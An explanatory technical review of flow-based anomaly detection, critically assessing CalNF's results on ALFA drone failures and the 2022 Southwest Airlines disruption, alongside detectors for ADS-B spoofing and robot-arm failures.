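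Even resampling by flight can't make up for having too few failed flights. With one failed flight and ten normal ones, 35 percent of the resamples contain no failure, so AUROC is undefined for them. Resampling failed and normal flights separately avoids this, but every resample then contains the same failed flight, and the interval reflects only differences between normal flights. With two failed flights, each resample contains the first twice, the second twice, or one of each, so a narrow interval might mean only that these two flights were alike.

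A detection rate measured on only a few failed flights is very uncertain. If a detector catches the only failed flight in a test, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example in which a model classifies seven of ten participants correctly. The interval for its accuracy runs from 35 to 93 percent. A detector that caught ten failed flights out of ten would have an interval from 69 to 100 percent. For the interval to start at 95 percent, the detector would have to catch 72 out of 72, which is twice the number of faulty flights, across all fault types, that *TGTV* took from ALFA.

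## How well did the ELBO score detect unseen drone failures?

Dawson and colleagues tested CalNF's alarm score on one failed drone flight that was absent from its training data. CalNF reached an AUROC of 0.70 and an AUCPR of 0.66, better than guessing, but a flow with a hand-tuned KL penalty did slightly better on both measures. Because the test included only one failed flight, chance could have strongly affected these results.

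### The ALFA flights

The flights come from ALFA, which Kabaoglu and Sariel describe as the most commonly used drone anomaly dataset. Keipour and colleagues recorded the whole dataset at an airport near Pittsburgh. They modified the autopilot's software so an operator on the ground could cut the engine or freeze a control surface during autonomous flight. The disabled parts worked again as soon as the safety pilot took over.

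The processed part of ALFA contains 47 flights. The full list shows 23 with engine failures, 14 with control-surface faults and ten with no fault. *TGTV* has a matching count of 36 faulty flights, ten normal ones and one without a label. ALFA's abstract instead gives 23 engine failures and 24 control-surface faults, and several later papers repeat these numbers.

| Fault | Flights | Seconds before the fault | Seconds after the fault |
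|---|---|---|---|
| Engine loses all power | 23 | 2,282 | 362 |
| Rudder stuck to the left | 1 | 60 | 9 |
| Rudder stuck to the right | 2 | 107 | 32 |
| Elevator stuck in neutral | 2 | 181 | 23 |
| Left aileron stuck in neutral | 3 | 228 | 183 |
| Right aileron stuck in neutral | 4 | 442 | 231 |
| Both ailerons stuck in neutral | 1 | 66 | 36 |
| Rudder and aileron stuck in neutral | 1 | 116 | 27 |
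| No fault | 10 | 558 | none |

Keipour and colleagues report totals of 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes after a fault, although the rows of their table add up to about 67 and 15. Engine failures make up 23 of the 37 faults, so a detector can do well on ALFA as a whole while missing most of the rarer types.

Keipour and colleagues recommend comparing detectors by counting flights instead of readings, so that a flight with any false alarm counts as a mistake. They also recommend reporting the average and longest delay between a fault and its alarm. Dawson and colleagues report none of these measures. Their AUROC and AUCPR treat every reading as a separate case.

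### Which failures were in the test?

Dawson and colleagues describe the task as detecting "previously-unseen failures", but they don't say what type of failure was in the training data or in the test. The held-out flight could therefore contain a new type of failure or a new instance of a type already in the training data.

The two failures in the test are probably not ALFA's two elevator failures, even though the paper's example plot shows an elevator failure. If the ten normal flights in the training data are the ten ALFA flights without a fault, which last 558 seconds in total, their 2,235 readings were taken at almost exactly four per second. At that rate, the two test failures, with 58 and 69 readings, last about 14.5 and 17 seconds, or 32 seconds in total. ALFA's two elevator failures last only 23 seconds in total.

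The two flights with the rudder stuck to the right contain exactly 32 seconds of failure in total. That match could be a coincidence, because engine failures in ALFA last 16 seconds on average, so many pairs of them would probably fit too, and a pair of different faults might as well. Dawson and colleagues write that their failures involve deactivated control surfaces, which suggests they weren't engine failures, but Keipour and colleagues sometimes count the engine as a control surface. The code released with CalNF should show which flights Dawson and colleagues used.

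An AUROC of 0.70 would be more impressive if the unseen failure was a different type from the one used in training. Two rudder failures on the same plane should change its response to commands in much the same way, so a model trained on one should detect the other. But a score based on known failures can rank a new type as less suspicious than normal flight.

### The detection results

The table shows the mean and standard deviation over four random seeds. NF-AD is a flow-based detector without a penalty, and two variants add the KL and Wasserstein penalties described earlier. Dawson and colleagues left out the air-traffic problem for lack of data. They also left out the 2D crescents because every method was nearly perfect on them.

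| Method | Drone AUROC | Drone AUCPR | Seismic AUROC | Seismic AUCPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF-AD | 0.65 ± 0.17 | 0.56 ± 0.23 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.03 |
| NF-AD with KL penalty | 0.74 ± 0.09 | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.77 ± 0.03 |
| NF-AD with Wasserstein penalty | 0.54 ± 0.08 | 0.41 ± 0.08 | 0.65 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Ensemble | 0.50 ± 0.00 | 0.36 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.10 | 0.78 ± 0.09 |
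| CalNF | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |

On the seismic problem, CalNF has the best mean on both measures. Its lead over NF-AD is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably not due to the random seeds. Its lead over the ensemble is less than one standard error.

On the drone problem, the KL variant has the best mean on both measures. Its mean AUROC is 0.04 higher than CalNF's, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so four seeds aren't enough to tell which is better. They also aren't enough to tell whether CalNF is better than plain NF-AD. Dawson and colleagues conclude that CalNF gives "better, more consistent performance" at detection, but their drone results don't support "better".

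Tuning complicates the comparison with the KL variant. CalNF used the same settings on every problem, but Dawson and colleagues tuned the KL variant's penalty by hand, and they don't say which data they used. If they chose the setting that worked best on the test flight, the variant's 0.74 is higher than an engineer could expect in practice.

The claim that CalNF is more consistent has better support. Across four seeds, its AUROC on the drone problem has a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for NF-AD and 0.09 for the KL variant. Four seeds give only a rough estimate, but an F-test suggests that the difference from NF-AD is probably real (p ≈ 0.02). The difference from the KL variant is less certain (p ≈ 0.10).

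Consistency between training runs matters when there is no second failed flight for checking a trained model. If the results follow a bell curve, about one NF-AD training run in five would produce a detector that is worse than guessing, compared with hardly any runs of CalNF or the KL variant. CalNF's smaller variation is therefore an advantage over NF-AD, but it matters less against the KL variant, whose higher mean makes up for most of its bad runs.

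### Explaining a failure and detecting it

CalNF's ELBO on the held-out drone failure was far higher than the KL-penalty method's, but CalNF was no better at detecting the failure. A model can have a high ELBO on failures and still detect them poorly if it also fits normal readings well. On the seismic problem, though, the methods with higher ELBOs also had higher AUROCs.

The ensemble had the second-best ELBO on the drone failure, after CalNF, but its AUROC was exactly 0.50 for all four seeds. Random scores would also give an average AUROC of 0.50, but in a test this small it would vary by about 0.04 from seed to seed. The ensemble most likely gave every reading the same score, perhaps because of a numerical or programming error. Its result on this problem is therefore weak evidence against ensembles as detectors.

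If all scores are equal, average precision equals the share of failures, so the ensemble's AUCPR implies that about 36 percent of the test readings came from failures. With 69 failure readings, that leaves about 123 normal ones, or half a minute of flight.

Dawson and colleagues don't say where those normal readings came from. If the training data used all ten fault-free flights, as the arithmetic above suggests, the normal test readings must have come either from the training data or from the start of a flight that later failed. In the first case, the test would be easier than real use, because any model trained on normal flights would already have fitted those readings.

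### What did NF-AD learn from?

Dawson and colleagues call NF-AD "supervised", although they cite CFLOW-AD for it, and CFLOW-AD learns from defect-free images only. So does DifferNet, another of the three flow-based detectors they cite. NF-AD might therefore be trained on normal data only, in which case the comparison would show whether adding one failed flight helps.

Other details suggest that NF-AD did learn from the failed flight. The KL penalty acts on a failure posterior, so it has no obvious use in a detector without one. If the KL variant is NF-AD plus this penalty, then plain NF-AD is presumably a flow fitted to the failure data without the penalty. NF-AD's results also vary widely between seeds, which fits this interpretation. A flow trained on 58 readings can easily overfit differently with each seed, while one trained on 2,235 normal readings should be more stable.

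If that is right, every detector in the table used the failed flight, and the table compares ways to stop a flow from overfitting to one failure. It includes no detector trained only on normal data, so readers can't tell whether the failed flight improved detection. It also includes no classifier trained on many labelled failures.

Even if NF-AD trained on normal data alone, the evidence for CalNF is weak. Adding the failed flight would have raised the mean AUROC from 0.65 to 0.70, a gain well within the variation between seeds.

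### How good is an AUROC of 0.70?

As a rough guide, with an AUROC of 0.70, a threshold that catches half of the failure readings also flags 23 percent of the normal ones, assuming that both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread.

In a test set with 36 percent failures, 55 percent of those alarms would be correct. Failures are far rarer in service. If failures occupy one second in 30,000, as in the earlier example, and there are four readings a second, the same threshold would cause about 3,300 false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in 14,000 would be correct.

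The AUROC of 0.70 is also less certain than "± 0.03" suggests. Even if the 69 failure readings and 123 normal readings were all independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 0.62 to 0.78. Neighbouring readings are not independent, so the interval is wider even for this one flight.

The paper's appendix makes this result look weaker still. Dawson and colleagues write there that the anomaly in their example flight, an elevator failure, is "relatively easy to detect" and that the real challenge is to understand how the plane's behaviour has changed, so that engineers can design a controller to recover it. The example may not be the test flight, but if ALFA's failures are generally this obvious, a good detector should do much better than 0.70.

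Part of the explanation may be that each CalNF score covers a single step, in which the plane's three angles change only slightly and noise can hide the effect of the fault. A plot of the flight shows the commanded and measured angles drifting apart over several seconds. Some steps after a fault will also look normal. If the rudder sticks close to the position the autopilot is commanding, the plane flies as usual, but ALFA already labels the reading as a failure.

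Combining scores from several steps could greatly improve detection. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width and the steps were independent, averaging the scores from 16 steps, or about four seconds of flight, would raise an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98. Real steps are correlated, so the improvement would be smaller. Dawson and colleagues report no scores for longer stretches, so their test doesn't measure how well CalNF would work as a practical alarm.

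CalNF's drone model also uses only the plane's actual and commanded orientation. It leaves out airspeed and engine speed, which should be among the clearest signs of an engine failure. This choice makes sense for studying how a damaged plane responds to its controls, but it puts CalNF at a disadvantage as a general detector.

The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a simple rule, such as an alarm that goes off whenever the commanded and measured angles differ by more than a fixed amount for two seconds. This rule would need no neural network and no recorded failure. If it had an AUROC of 0.90 on the same flight, there would be little reason to use CalNF to detect this failure, though CalNF might still help to explain it.

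### Other detectors tested on ALFA

Some detectors for ALFA learn from normal flight only. The one in *Diffuse to Detect* (Gong, Du and You, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to predict the noise added to data. To test a reading, the detector adds a little noise to it and uses the network to predict that noise. For normal readings, the predictions should follow a standard bell curve, and a fault should make them deviate from it.

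The predicted noise is closely related to a likelihood score. Gong and colleagues show that it is roughly proportional to the slope of the log-density around the reading. They turn it into an anomaly score either by comparing it with stored predictions for normal readings or by passing it to a second network. They set the alarm threshold from the highest scores on normal training data, so this step requires no failure data.

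The two versions had F1 scores of 0.990 and 0.981 on ALFA, where an alarm that never switched off would score about 0.3. Gong and colleagues list 0.893 for an earlier transformer and 0.812 for an "ALFA baseline". They cite the ALFA paper for the baseline. Keipour and colleagues propose measures in that paper but report no detector's results, so the origin of the 0.812 figure is unclear.

These scores are much higher than CalNF's results suggest is possible, but they may be too optimistic. Gong and colleagues used 70 percent of the data for training, 15 percent for validation and 15 percent for testing, but they don't make clear whether they kept each flight in one set. They also resampled the recordings to 50 readings a second, although ALFA records most signals at 25 a second or fewer, so many neighbouring readings are nearly identical.

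A random split of individual readings would make the false-alarm rate look too low. Gong and colleagues also write that the method had no false positives on ALFA, which contradicts their precision figures of 0.991 and 0.994.

A second dataset, BASiC, provides some support for the method. It has 70 drone flights and more than seven hours of data. The two versions had F1 scores of 0.965 and 0.944 on it, compared with 0.698 for the transformer, but the same question about the split applies.

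*Transformer-Based Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots*, a 2025 paper by Villaboni, Bazzani and colleagues, gives no detection score for ALFA, although its abstract claims good detection performance on that dataset. The paper uses Sentinel, a transformer that learns to reconstruct normal data and takes the reconstruction error as its anomaly score. The F1 scores, which average 0.886, come from five other datasets covering spacecraft, computer servers and a water-treatment plant.

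For ALFA, Villaboni and colleagues report how Sentinel's attention weights, which determine how strongly it relates one signal to another, change after an engine failure. For example, ground speed appeared in 147 of the patterns they found during failures and in 86 of those they found during normal flight. This might help engineers trace a fault, but it doesn't show how many failures Sentinel would detect or how often it would raise a false alarm.

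These tests differ too much to rank the methods. The table includes *TGTV*, a supervised detector, because it at least keeps whole flights out of training.

| Detector | Training data | Data behind each score | Test data | Result on ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalNF | ten normal flights and one failed flight | one step of about a quarter of a second | one failed flight and some normal readings | AUROC 0.70, AUCPR 0.66 |
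| Diffuse to Detect | normal flight | one reading and its recent history | 15 percent of the data | F1 0.98 to 0.99 |
| Sentinel | normal data | 100 readings | not stated for ALFA | no detection score |
| TGTV | flights labelled normal or faulty | four seconds | whole held-out flights | AUCPR 0.976 |

The gap between AUCPRs of 0.66 and 0.976 reflects differences in the number of labelled failures, window length, choice of signals and share of failures in each test set, as well as in the methods. To measure what a single failed flight adds, researchers could train one flow on ALFA's normal flights and another on the same flights plus one failed flight. They could then test both on all the remaining failed flights, using the same signals and windows, and report results separately for the fault type used in training and for the other types.

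## What has been shown for air traffic?

Dawson and colleagues lacked the data to test CalNF as a failure detector on air traffic. They tested failure modelling instead, asking whether CalNF could infer from a few disrupted days at Southwest Airlines what had changed inside the airline's network.

Dawson and colleagues label this benchmark ATC, for air traffic control, which is misleading because it models one airline's flights. Controllers keep aircraft apart and decide when they may take off and land, while an airline decides which plane and crew fly each route. Controllers affect the benchmark only as one of several sources of ground delay.

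### How the network model works

The model works through a day's flight schedule in 15-minute steps. A flight waits if its airport has no aircraft available, and otherwise joins a runway queue shared with arriving planes.

The time needed to serve a plane in the queue is random and covers taxiing, de-icing and delays by controllers. Its average differs between airports. After take-off, the model draws a flight time from a bell curve around the route's average, and the plane then joins the queue at its destination. After landing, it can't fly again until its turnaround time has passed.

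Queues can turn a small local problem into a large one. Suppose 12 planes an hour join a queue at random and each takes an average of three minutes to serve. In the long run, a plane spends an average of 7.5 minutes in the queue, including its own service. If de-icing raises the average service time to 4.5 minutes, the average time in the queue rises to 45 minutes. Those planes reach their next airports late, which can delay flights in places with good weather.

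The full model also decides at random whether to cancel each flight that is due to leave. If an airport has a aircraft available for d departures, the probability of cancelling each flight is

P(cancelled) = 1 − (1 − p) × σ(10a/d).

Here p is the airport's baseline cancellation rate and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 3 percent, the cancellation probability is 3 percent when there is an aircraft for every flight and 15 percent when there are two aircraft for ten flights. Dawson and colleagues write that it approaches 1 as aircraft run out, but the printed formula gives 51.5 percent when there are no aircraft. The difference may matter little if the program makes a new random draw each time a flight waits, since four draws would cancel 94 percent of flights with no aircraft available.

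### The four-airport benchmark

The benchmark uses a smaller version of the model, with Southwest's four busiest airports and no cancellations. Its 24 latent variables are four turnaround times, four service times and 16 travel times. Four airports have only 12 routes between them, so the other four travel times must be for trips from an airport to itself. The flight data contain no information about such trips.

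Dawson and colleagues also mention overnight aircraft reserves in the main text, but they list them as a variable only for the ten-airport version. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether CalNF can infer these reserves, the subject of the paper's main finding about Southwest.

Each data point is a whole day. The nine normal days come from 1 to 20 December 2022. The eight failure days come from 21 to 30 December, with four for training and four for testing.

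The eight failure days include both disruption and recovery. According to its *Final Summary and Action Plan* (2023), Southwest Airlines cut its schedule from a peak of about 4,000 flights a day to about 1,500 for a few days from 27 December, and resumed normal operations on 30 December. At least two of the failure days must come from this recovery period, when the remaining flights may have run fairly smoothly.

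All eight days belong to one crisis, so even a perfect AUROC in a detection test on them would have shown only that a model trained on some days of that crisis could recognise the others.

### The Southwest crisis

Winter Storm Elliott reached Denver on 21 December 2022. According to Dawson and colleagues, Southwest's cancellations rose from under 5 percent of its flights to over 50 percent by 24 December. The airline then began cancelling flights in advance to reset its network, and cancellations peaked at 77 percent. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) reports 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers. The department penalized Southwest for poor customer service, late refunds and missing flight notifications. It closed a separate investigation into unrealistic scheduling without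 making a finding.

Dawson and colleagues applied CalNF to the first four days, before most of the manual intervention. For part of the analysis, they used the ten busiest airports, which gave 140 latent variables and 405 to 497 flights a day.

| Quantity | How it is known | 21 to 24 December |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | recorded | rose from under 5 percent to over 50 percent of flights |
| Severe cold | recorded | Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas, but not Las Vegas |
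| Service times | inferred by CalNF | rose at Denver, Midway and Dallas, with no significant rise at Las Vegas |
| Aircraft at the start of each day | inferred by CalNF | no detectable change on the first day, then a growing shortage at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix |
| Cause of the shortage | suggested by Dawson and colleagues | the storm interrupted aircraft routes through Denver and Midway |

The service times are the more convincing result. The model receives no weather data, yet its estimates showed slower service only at the three airports with severe cold. The test covers just four airports, but the result also fits Southwest's later move to arrange for more de-icing pads at Dallas, Denver and Midway, as well as at Nashville.

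The shortage of aircraft is harder to verify. Dawson and colleagues point out that nearly half of the aircraft bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix pass through Denver or Midway. In MIT's account, Dawson describes a plane that starts the day in California, flies to Denver and ends the day in Las Vegas. If the storm holds it in Denver, Las Vegas begins the next day one plane short. This mechanism is plausible, but the model could infer a shortage at Las Vegas even if no planes were missing.

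One reason is that the cancellation rule depends only on the airport of origin. If Southwest cancels a flight from Las Vegas to Denver because Denver is closed, the model can only account for it with a higher baseline cancellation rate or fewer aircraft at Las Vegas. Such cancellations must have been common, because the airline cancelled almost all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December to the morning of 23 December.

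The model also omits most of the network, since its 405 to 497 daily flights are about a tenth of Southwest's holiday peak. If a plane flies to Las Vegas from an airport outside the ten and then on to Phoenix, the model includes only the second flight and has to treat the plane as having already been in Las Vegas. If the storm stops the first flight, the model may infer that Las Vegas started the day with fewer aircraft.

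### Missing aircraft or missing crews?

The model does not include crews, which both the airline and its pilots described as central to the crisis. Southwest's chief operating officer told a Senate committee that a weather event had turned into a crew-scheduling event by 24 December (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). A quarter of the airline's flight crews are based at Denver and Midway, and they usually work three-day assignments across the network. When a crew's first flight is cancelled, its later flights have no crew, wherever they depart from. The number of late changes then overwhelmed the staff and software that reassign crews.

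Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, gave the same hearing a harsher account in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*. He said that one program at Southwest rearranged aircraft with little regard for crews, while another rearranged crews, and its changes could conflict with the first program's. Murray blames years of underinvestment, not the airline's point-to-point network, which has no central hubs. The union and management each had an interest in how the blame was divided, but they agree that the airline lost the ability to match crews with planes. *Complexity of increasing knowledge flows*, an academic commentary, likewise describes attention shifting from the network's shape to the crew-assignment software.

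Murray also quotes a 26 December message from Watterson, who wrote "We had aircraft that were available" and explained that the problem was matching crew members with them. CalNF's model can't distinguish a plane that sits at Las Vegas without a crew from a plane that isn't there, because the flight doesn't leave in either case. The inferred shortage is therefore best understood as a shortage of aircraft ready to fly. Some planes probably were in the wrong place, since Southwest flew 517 empty flights to bring planes and crews back together.

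Comparing CalNF's estimates with public flight records could provide a partial check on whether Las Vegas really lost aircraft. Dawson and colleagues treat aircraft positions as hidden, but *RecovAir* (2025), a simulator of airline disruptions, gets starting positions from these government records. The records list the tail number of the plane that flew each route, so a plane's first scheduled flight of the day shows where it started.

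The check would be imperfect because the records show the plane finally assigned to a flight, not the one originally planned, and omit international and empty flights. The number of missing flights is also unclear. *RecovAir* reports about 1,500 empty flights on 22 December alone, nearly three times Murray's total for the whole crisis.

*RecovAir* simulates both aircraft and crews, but its crew positions are estimates. With a simple rule for reassigning planes and crews, its simulation of 22 December produced 15.9 percent more cancellations and 12.8 percent more minutes of delay than Southwest's actual operation. This similarity doesn't show which resource ran short, because the simulation's limits on hourly departures and arrivals were based on what happened that day.

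### Could reserves give early warning?

Dawson and colleagues suggest that falling reserves at Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas might help detect future disruptions. According to MIT, the researchers call reserves a "leading indicator" and propose a system that continually compares current data with normal operations. Fan said in May 2025 that her laboratory was still working on such systems.

The timing in the Southwest case gives this idea only limited support. CalNF detected no change in aircraft numbers on 21 December, and the shortage it inferred grew over the next three days. By Southwest's own timeline, mass cancellations began on 22 December, so the inferred shortage appeared at about the same time as the cancellations rather than before them. It might still have helped to predict that the crisis would worsen after the storm passed, but a simple count of cancellations was also rising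 throughout those days.

The estimates would also have come late. CalNF uses a day's departures and arrivals to infer how many aircraft an airport had that morning. A live system would have to estimate the number from a few hours of flights, and Dawson and colleagues don't report how accurate that estimate would be.

A single crisis also can't show how often the warning would be false. Reserves may fall on many winter days without a crisis following. Researchers could run the model on several years of flight data, raise an alarm whenever the estimated reserves fall below a threshold, and count the false alarms per year. They could compare the result with that of a simpler alarm based on cancellations or late departures.

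Other failures are available for such a test. Murray describes nearly a dozen smaller breakdowns at Southwest over 15 years, including one in October 2021 that began with thunderstorms in Florida and led to more than 2,200 cancellations. A model trained on the 2022 crisis could be tested on this separate failure. The two are fairly similar, since the airline lost control of its crew schedules both times.

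Southwest knows where its planes are, so an inferred estimate of reserves would be more useful to outsiders, such as regulators or researchers, who can't see the airline's internal data. After the crisis, Southwest upgraded a dashboard of leading indicators, which covers worsening conditions and impending late cancellations and has set criteria for when staff should escalate a problem. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) later waived the last $11 million of the fine because the airline had improved its punctuality and invested $112.4 million in network control, including tools for aircraft and crew recovery. The order credits the investment as a whole and doesn't measure how well any alarm works.

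### Detecting anomalies in aircraft positions

Monitoring individual aircraft is a different problem with far more data. Most airliners broadcast their position, altitude and speed about once or twice a second through a system called ADS-B. The broadcasts aren't authenticated, so an attacker can transmit false ones, which a detector has to distinguish from real ones.

*New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) reviews several neural detectors for this task. One, by Luo and colleagues, uses a variational autoencoder to reconstruct each message. A second method learns a boundary around the reconstruction errors of normal messages and raises an alarm when an error falls outside it. The variational autoencoder is related to the ELBO methods described earlier, but this detector scores messages by reconstruction error, not likelihood.

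Another detector, by Akerman and colleagues, combines messages from all the aircraft in an area into a sequence of images. This gives it context that single-aircraft detectors lack. According to the review, detectors with such context are the best at recognising sophisticated attacks, such as a false position that drifts slowly away from the true one, but even they aren't yet good enough for a safety-critical system.

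Slow drift is hard to detect from single steps. Suppose a false track drifts sideways by 2 metres a second, and normal sideways movement varies from second to second with a standard deviation of 10 metres. Under a bell curve, the drift raises the average anomaly score of each step by only 0.02, which is far too little to notice. After ten minutes, however, the aircraft appears 1.2 kilometres from its true position. If the steps were independent, the log-likelihood ratio between this drift and normal flight would total about 12 on average, which is strong evidence. The detector would have to accumulate evidence over the whole period and also rule out an ordinary change of course.

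Labels are easier to obtain for false messages than for airline disruptions, because researchers who insert false messages into recorded traffic know which ones are false. But a detector may then learn traces of the insertion method, as with the artificial robot failures described earlier, and may perform well in tests but miss real attacks.

Normalizing flows can model aircraft paths directly. To plan air taxi routes, *Toward Safe Integration of UAM in Terminal Airspace* (2025) uses a conditional flow to predict where conventional aircraft near an airport will go, given their recent longitude, latitude and altitude. The study simulates an air taxi in a proposed lane and measures how close it comes horizontally to other aircraft within 1,000 feet of its altitude.

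The same flow could provide an anomaly score, the negative log-density of an aircraft's actual path given its earlier positions. The study uses the flow for prediction, so its results don't show how well such a score would detect dangerous flights. An unusual path can be safe, as when a pilot abandons a landing and circles to try again. Two aircraft can also be on a collision course while each follows a common path, and a flow that scores them separately would give both a normal score.

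## How well do flows trained only on normal operation detect robot failures?

Robot arms are well suited to testing flows trained only on normal operation, because an arm can repeat a task hundreds of times and researchers can safely stage failures. On two benchmarks of staged failures, one with a real industrial robot and one in simulation, the best flows had average AUROCs of about 0.93. Other tests gave more mixed results, partly because robots often behave in unusual but harmless ways.

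### An industrial robot that repeats one task

In *The voraus-AD Dataset for Anomaly Detection in Robot Applications*, Brockmann, Rudolph and colleagues (2023) recorded a six-axis arm picking up a can from a conveyor belt and putting it down elsewhere. Each run lasts about 11 seconds and has 130 signals, such as joint positions, torques and motor currents. They trained on 948 normal runs, then tested on 419 later normal runs and 755 runs with one of 12 staged problems. They chose subtle problems that the robot's own safety system would miss, such as brushing against a hanging cable.

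Their detector, MVT-Flow, is a Real NVP flow whose networks extract patterns over time. It scores each complete run by its negative log-likelihood. The table shows AUROCs for some of the 12 problems.

| Problem | MVT-Flow | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Extra friction in a joint | 0.97 | 0.89 (autoencoder) |
| Can dropped on the way | 0.96 | 0.89 (hidden Markov model) |
| Can never gripped | 0.95 | 1.00 (several, including nearest neighbour) |
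| Collision with a cable | 0.85 | 0.92 (hidden Markov model) |
| Can of the wrong weight | 0.85 | 0.91 (hidden Markov model) |
| Average over all 12 | 0.94 | 0.87 (hidden Markov model) |

MVT-Flow did best on eight of the 12 problems. However, a method that measures the distance to the most similar normal run perfectly detected when the robot failed to grip the can. GANF, another flow, which learns a graph of the sensors, averaged 0.80, below the autoencoder's 0.85. MVT-Flow also needed many normal runs, and its AUROC fell when Brockmann and colleagues trained it on fewer.

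MVT-Flow can raise an alarm only after the run has ended. *Detecting Unsafe Behavior in Neural Network Imitation Policies for Caregiving Robotics* (Tytarenko, 2024) adapted it to unfinished runs by cutting training runs short at random points and giving the shortest pieces less weight. On four simulated tasks, such as feeding a patient, the adapted version had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 after a tenth of the maximum running time, compared with 0.40 to 0.72 for the original.

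By the end of the maximum time, the adapted version reached 0.91 to 1.00, but these later figures may be inflated. Failed runs lasted the full time, while most successful ones finished after half to three-quarters of it. A detector could therefore do well late in a run just by picking up that the run had not ended.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many newer robots use a policy, a neural network that chooses the next movements from camera images and the robot's state. In imitation learning, the policy learns from human demonstrations. Successful runs of such a policy can differ from one another much more than the runs of a robot that repeats a fixed program.

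Xu and colleagues built their detector, FAIL-Detect, for such policies. They tried several scores, two of which use a continuous flow trained on observations from successful demonstrations. One, called lopO, is the ordinary log-likelihood. It is hard to compute accurately because observations contain 274 to 6,732 numbers and the calculation has to add up how much the flow stretches space along the whole path. The other, logpZO, transforms the observation into noise and uses the squared length of the noise vector as the anomaly score, without accounting for the stretching.

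The logpZO score may not measure a density. According to the paper's appendix, the program computes the noise in a single step. If training pairs each observation with unrelated random noise, as is standard, a perfectly trained network would return the average noise, which is zero, for every observation. A high score would then come from the network's error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs, so logpZO would be more like a reconstruction error than a likelihood.

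Xu and colleagues tested the scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing gives 50 percent. The best score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. An engineer would have to choose one score in advance and would probably do somewhat worse.

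logpZO was the most consistent score, with random network distillation close behind. That method trains one network to copy the outputs of another and uses the copying error as the score. logpZO was also fast, taking about 0.04 seconds per step, whereas a rival method that compares 256 possible plans took 1.45 seconds.

### RC-NF: adding the task and the robot's state

*RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conditional flow that models how objects move, given what the robot is doing and its assigned task. An image-segmentation program finds the relevant objects in the video and marks points on each one. The flow computes the probability density of these points over 12 time steps, given the arm's joint angles, gripper state and position. The base distribution has a different centre for each task, so the same movement can be probable in one task and improbable in another.

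RC-NF was trained on 50 successful demonstrations of each of ten simulated household tasks. LIBERO-Anomaly-10, a benchmark created to test it, has three types of failure: the gripper stays open when it should grasp an object, the gripper loses its friction and the object slips, or the robot moves a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. The table gives AUROC followed by average precision.

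| Failure | RC-NF | FAIL-Detect | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper stays open | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.96 |
| Object slips | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.87 |
| Wrong compartment | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
| Average | 0.931 / 0.949 | 0.718 / 0.770 | 0.850 / 0.851 |

GPT-5 received one image per second and rated the robot's behaviour from 0 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 did slightly worse on average, with AUROCs of 0.819 and 0.821. These language models all date from 2025, so the comparison may not hold for current ones. They also had no demonstrations to learn from.

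RC-NF's lead over GPT-5 comes mostly from the book task. For the two gripper failures, the difference in AUROC is only 0.02 to 0.03, and Zhou and colleagues give no standard deviations. The average is weighted by the number of tasks each failure covers, which is ten for each gripper failure and three for the wrong compartment.

The gap between RC-NF and FAIL-Detect is much larger, but RC-NF received the task and the positions of the relevant objects as input, while FAIL-Detect used image features and the robot's state. Zhou and colleagues also kept the settings from FAIL-Detect's published code, so tuning it for these tasks might have improved its results.

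Removing the robot's state from RC-NF's inputs lowered its average AUROC from 0.931 to 0.715. The drop was largest for the open gripper, from 0.93 to 0.63, because an object that the robot fails to pick up stays where it is. This looks normal without information showing that the arm should be lifting the object. Average precision on the same failure was still 0.86, probably because most of the test readings came after the failure began.

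Without the task information, the average fell to 0.864. Zhou and colleagues then added correct demonstrations of putting the book in each of the other three compartments to the training data. Every movement in the test was now familiar from training, so only the instruction determined whether it was correct. RC-NF did almost as well as before, but its AUROC dropped to around 0.6 without the task information, and FAIL-Detect's dropped to about 0.5.

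RC-NF takes 86.7 milliseconds to process a frame on an ordinary graphics card, including 50 for finding the objects and 30 for the flow. This is within the advertised 100 milliseconds, but it excludes the time a failure takes to produce an unusual movement, which may be longer. Zhou and colleagues show RC-NF reacting on a real arm when a drawer closes unexpectedly or a ball leaves the gripper, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates for these tests.

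### Setting a threshold without failures

Conformal calibration is a way to choose an alarm threshold from successful runs alone. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use a simple version:

1. Set aside n successful runs that played no part in training.
2. Score every time step and keep only the highest score from each run, its peak.
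3. Sort the n peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and use the peak at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. During operation, raise an alarm as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose n is 19 and α is 5 percent. The position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If a new successful run is like the others, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

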